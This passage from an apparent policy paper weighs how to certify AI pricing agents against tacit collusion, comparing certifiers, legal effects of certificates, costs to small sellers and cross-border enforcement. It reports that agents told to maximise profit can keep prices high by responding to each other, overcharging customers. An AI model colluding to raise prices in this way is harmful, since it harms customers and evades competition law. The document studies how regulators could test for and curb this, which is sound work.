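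The federal Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar reintroduced in 2025, would ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' non-public data. It would also presume an agreement in some cases where competitors use the same algorithm. The ban would not cover agents like those that Fish and colleagues tested, because they saw only their rivals' prices, which any customer can see.

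In France, the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* examines competition in the AI agents sector, including agents that help people shop. The opinion is advisory, so it does not oblige anyone to test an agent. India's competition authority published voluntary guidance on self-audits alongside its 2025 study of AI and competition.

None of these measures requires a firm to show, before it uses an agent, that the agent competes. Jain and Kiran, two software engineers writing in a personal capacity, come closer to such a requirement by proposing that firms disclose their agents' prompts and run simulations with differently worded prompts before deployment. They also want regulators to define safe harbours, conditions under which a firm can be sure it is acting lawfully.

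Jain and Kiran's proposal for simulation testing is based on a small experiment with Google's Gemini, in which two firms decided how much of two products to make. With a prompt about efficiency, the firms divided the products between them after two rounds. With a prompt about beating the competitor, they had only partly specialised by the fifth. Each version ran for ten rounds, and Jain and Kiran describe no repeat runs, so the difference could be due to chance. Simulation testing would be sensible even then, because larger experiments have also found that prompt wording changes prices. But Jain and Kiran would leave the testing to the firm.

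### Who could run the tests

A certifier needs the skill to build good markets, independence from the firms it tests, and some protection against capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates.

| Certifier | Skill | Independence | Likeliest form of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm itself | Knows its agent and its market well | None | The firm designs a test that its agent will pass |
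| Online marketplace | Sees every seller's prices and sales | Depends on how it earns money | The operator protects its fees or its own products |
| Licensed private laboratory | Can specialise in testing agents | Depends on who chooses and pays it | The laboratory becomes lenient to attract clients |
| Competition authority | Knows markets, but may lack AI engineers | Has no fees or sales at stake | The authority depends on large firms for information and staff |

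Self-certification would be the quickest to introduce, since firms could begin without waiting for a new institution. But it would defeat much of the test's design, because a firm would know the scenarios in advance and would not have its competitors' agents to test against. It could also repeat the test until its agent passed and report only the last attempt. Outside review would help somewhat, as the FCA found that external auditors who checked trading firms' self-assessments often recommended improvements. However, an auditor who sees only the final report cannot count the failed attempts.

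An online marketplace is better suited to checking certificates than to issuing them. It could refuse automated prices from any agent without one. In India's system the exchange is the certifier, but a marketplace has different incentives. If a faulty algorithm disrupts trading, the exchange may have to halt the market, and traders may take their business elsewhere. A marketplace that takes a percentage of sales loses nothing when its sellers collude. Some marketplaces also sell their own products, so a seller that submitted its agent for testing would be showing its pricing strategy to a competitor.

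A competition authority does not have these conflicts, and can often demand confidential information from firms. It may also be more capable than its critics assume. The Autorité de la concurrence has tested how two AI agents handle shopping and refer to their sources, but running hundreds of simulated markets against hidden rivals is a much bigger task. Giving one body the power both to certify agents and to prosecute firms is also risky, because if a certified agent turned out to collude, the authority would have to admit its own mistake in order to act.

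Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a way to combine public authority with private skill. They argue that governments struggle to turn laws into technical requirements quickly enough, and that leaving standards to industry takes decisions about values away from elected institutions. In their system, the government decides what regulation must achieve. It then licenses private regulators, audits them, and requires firms to buy their services. The private regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways of meeting the government's goals. (Clark works at Anthropic, whose models would be among those tested.)

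The division of work suits pricing agents fairly well. A government would set the limit on overcharging, such as an average profit gain of 0.10, because how much to tolerate is a political decision. Licensed laboratories would build the simulated markets and run the tests. Since Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to work in several countries, a retailer might need only one set of tests, even if each country set its own limit.

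The proposal is harder to apply when the government checks the laboratories. Hadfield and Clark give the frequency of fraudulent transactions as one example of a measurable goal, and a government can count those transactions after they happen. Nobody can count overcharges without knowing the competitive price.

A government could test a certifying laboratory by secretly submitting agents that it knows will overcharge. If the laboratory rejects all of 59 such agents, the government can be 95 per cent confident that the laboratory would pass fewer than 5 per cent of agents like them. The government would also have to submit competitive agents, because otherwise a laboratory that rejected every agent would get a perfect score. The test would not show how well the laboratory recognises kinds of collusion that the government has not thought of.

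Deciding who chooses the laboratory is more difficult. If firms choose, laboratories have a reason to be lenient. If the government assigns laboratories at random and pays them from a common fund, it removes most of that reason, but also most of the competition for clients that is supposed to drive improvement. Random assignment seems better for pricing agents, because a false pass harms customers who have no say in which laboratory the firm hires, and laboratories would still compete for licences.

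A few large clients could also put pressure on laboratories. The Autorité de la concurrence reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 per cent of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. If model developers bought broad certificates for their customers, a laboratory might depend on these three companies for most of its income. If each customer instead bought a certificate for its own complete agent, the income would come from many more clients.

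As introduced, California's 2025 bill SB 813 proposed certification of AI systems by state-approved private bodies. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill was about pricing, but a similar system could license laboratories that test for collusion.

The best arrangement would probably have a competition authority set the limits, assign the laboratories and check them with its own agents, while marketplaces turn away agents without a certificate. This would leave out sellers that trade only through their own websites, so the law would have to give certificates some force there too.

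### What a certificate could do in law

A law could make certification a condition of using an agent, create a presumption against firms that use uncertified agents, or give certified firms a defence in court. The table shows how each would affect Shop A, the bookshop from the earlier example.

| Legal effect | The shop's agent has no certificate | The agent has a certificate but still overcharges |
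|---|---|---|
| **Condition of use** | The shop breaks the law by using the agent, whatever its prices | The certifier suspends the certificate, and the shop must stop using the agent |
| **Presumption** | In a lawsuit, the shop has to prove that its agent competed | Customers have to prove their case in the usual way |
| **Defence** | Customers have to prove their case in the usual way | The shop is not liable if it kept to the certificate's terms |

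Making certification a condition of use would require the smallest change to the concept of collusion. The violation would be using an agent without permission, so no court would have to find an agreement or calculate a competitive price. However, the requirement would apply to every firm with a pricing agent, including the many whose agents do no harm.

A certification requirement would be hard to enforce, because nobody can tell from a website whether a person or an agent chose a price. A regulator could require firms to record which agent set each price and under which certificate, as Indian exchanges do for orders. It could inspect those records when it had grounds for suspicion.

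With a presumption of collusion, firms could use untested agents at their own risk. Suppose two shops start using agents, and their prices rise by 13 per cent while their costs stay the same. If customers sued, the shops would have to show that their agents competed, perhaps by having a laboratory test them, and the customers would not have to prove collusion. Few firms would need a test, which would keep costs down. But by the time an agent was tested, customers would already have paid the higher prices, and the agent might no longer exist in its original form. A firm that wanted to be able to rebut the presumption would have to choose a model that it could save, and keep a copy of its agent.

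A legislature would also have to decide what courts should presume. If courts presumed only that the agents kept prices high by responding to each other, the shops could reply that this is legal without an agreement. The legislature would therefore have to make courts presume an agreement as well, or create a new offence of using an agent that overcharges.

Under current American law, a firm whose agent colludes tacitly is unlikely to be liable, so it has little need for a certificate that provides a legal defence. Such a certificate would be useful mainly to firms that feared being wrongly accused of an actual agreement to fix prices, but a pricing test cannot show whether managers made one. SB 813, as introduced, offered certified developers a defence in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage, so it would not have covered claims over high prices.

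Suppose a new law made firms liable for their agents' tacit collusion and accepted a certificate as a defence. In the standard two-seller market, with one period a day, an agent told to maximise profit overcharges its seller's customers by about $3,100 a year. American courts can triple the damages in competition cases, which would bring them to about $9,300. A certificate would cost the seller $9,700 in model calls, plus about $1,850 a year in profit lost by competing. A seller this small would do better to go without a certificate, even if it were certain to lose in court.

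For a retailer a hundred times as large, triple damages would be about $930,000. A certificate would cost it about $194,000, including $185,000 in lost profit. The retailer would apply only if it thought its chance of paying the damages was above 21 per cent. A firm whose agent already competed would give up no profit, so the certificate would cost it much less. A voluntary certificate might therefore attract mostly firms whose agents were already harmless.

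This is a strong argument for making certification compulsory where collusion would do the most damage, such as in large markets with few sellers. Elsewhere, a presumption would put some pressure on firms without requiring each one to pay for a test. Treating a certificate as a complete defence is harder to justify in either case, because an agent that passes in simulation may still overcharge real customers. A court could instead treat the certificate as evidence that the firm had been careful, and reduce the penalty while still requiring the firm to repay its customers.

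### Objections to compulsory certification

There are practical reasons to ban software from pricing in ways that are lawful for a manager, even if the ban can seem unfair. An examiner can run the same agent in hundreds of markets before it sets prices for real customers, but cannot do this with a manager. Thousands of firms may also use the same model, whereas a manager prices for one firm. These reasons add to Riemer and colleagues' reply about why courts tolerated tacit collusion.

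If only agents need certificates, firms have a reason to put a person nominally in charge. An agent could recommend $1.90 every morning and an employee could click "accept". Trading rules already deal with this. CMS reports that, in ESMA's view, trading can count as algorithmic even if a person intervenes before the order goes out, as long as a computer determined some part of it. A pricing law could likewise cover any agent whose recommendations a firm normally follows. It would not cover a manager who reads the agent's forecast and chooses a price independently. Some firms might also go back to human pricing to avoid the test, but customers would still be better off if people find tacit collusion harder than agents do.

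Other critics think existing law can adapt. Courts could treat the knowing adoption of the same agent by several firms as a concerted practice, and laws such as AB 325 already make it easier to bring cases about shared software. British law offers a stronger example, because after a market investigation the authorities can order changes without proving that any firm broke the law. In 2014, they found that coordination among cement producers was harming competition, and ordered the largest producer to sell a plant.

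A legal system can act against tacit collusion by investigating an industry, without certifying anyone. Such an investigation suits a national industry with a few large producers, but it would be far too slow and expensive for thousands of small online markets whose agents may change every few months. Countries with the power to act this way have less need for certification in their most concentrated industries than the United States, where collusion cases depend on proving an agreement.

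The cost to small firms is a serious objection. The test costs $9,700, which is more than the roughly $8,100 a year that a seller in the standard market earns at the competitive price, assuming one period a day. An exemption for small firms would remove this cost, and SEBI does something similar for investors who write their own algorithms and place orders slowly. But in pricing, a small firm can have a lot of power over its customers if it has only one competitor nearby. An exemption based on firm size could miss these markets, which include some of those in the German petrol study.

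Sharing the cost would be better. If a supplier certified one fixed agent for 1,000 similar shops, each shop would pay about $10. The supplier would have to lock the prompt, and the test would have to include self-play, because neighbouring shops would often use the same agent.

It may also be too early to give certification legal force. Nobody yet knows how well a certification test would predict real prices, and a regulator that wrote today's test into law might be stuck with it. Tacit collusion is hard to prove afterwards, which is a good reason to begin testing soon, but not to make every result binding.

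A regulator could start by requiring firms in a few markets to submit their agents for testing, without failing any of them. It would compare the results with the prices customers later paid, and introduce a pass mark only if the test predicted those prices reasonably well. Agents that did badly could still collude in the meantime. The statute should require only that agents be tested, and leave the scenarios and limits to the certifier, which could change them more easily than a legislature could.

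If the law applied only to agents running on domestic computers, a retailer could avoid certification by renting a server abroad. The requirement should therefore depend on where the customers are. American and European competition law already covers some foreign conduct that harms domestic customers. Collecting a fine from a small foreign seller would be difficult, but a marketplace could refuse its listings. Countries with similar limits could also accept one another's certificates under the mutual recognition arrangements that Hadfield and Clark describe.

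Foreign sellers with uncertified agents would have only a limited advantage over certified firms. A seller whose agent keeps its price high loses customers to any rival that undercuts it, so it gains little unless its competitors also collude, and certified agents would be the least likely to do so. The customers with the most to lose are those in countries without a certification law, where a firm and its competitors could all switch to uncertified agents.
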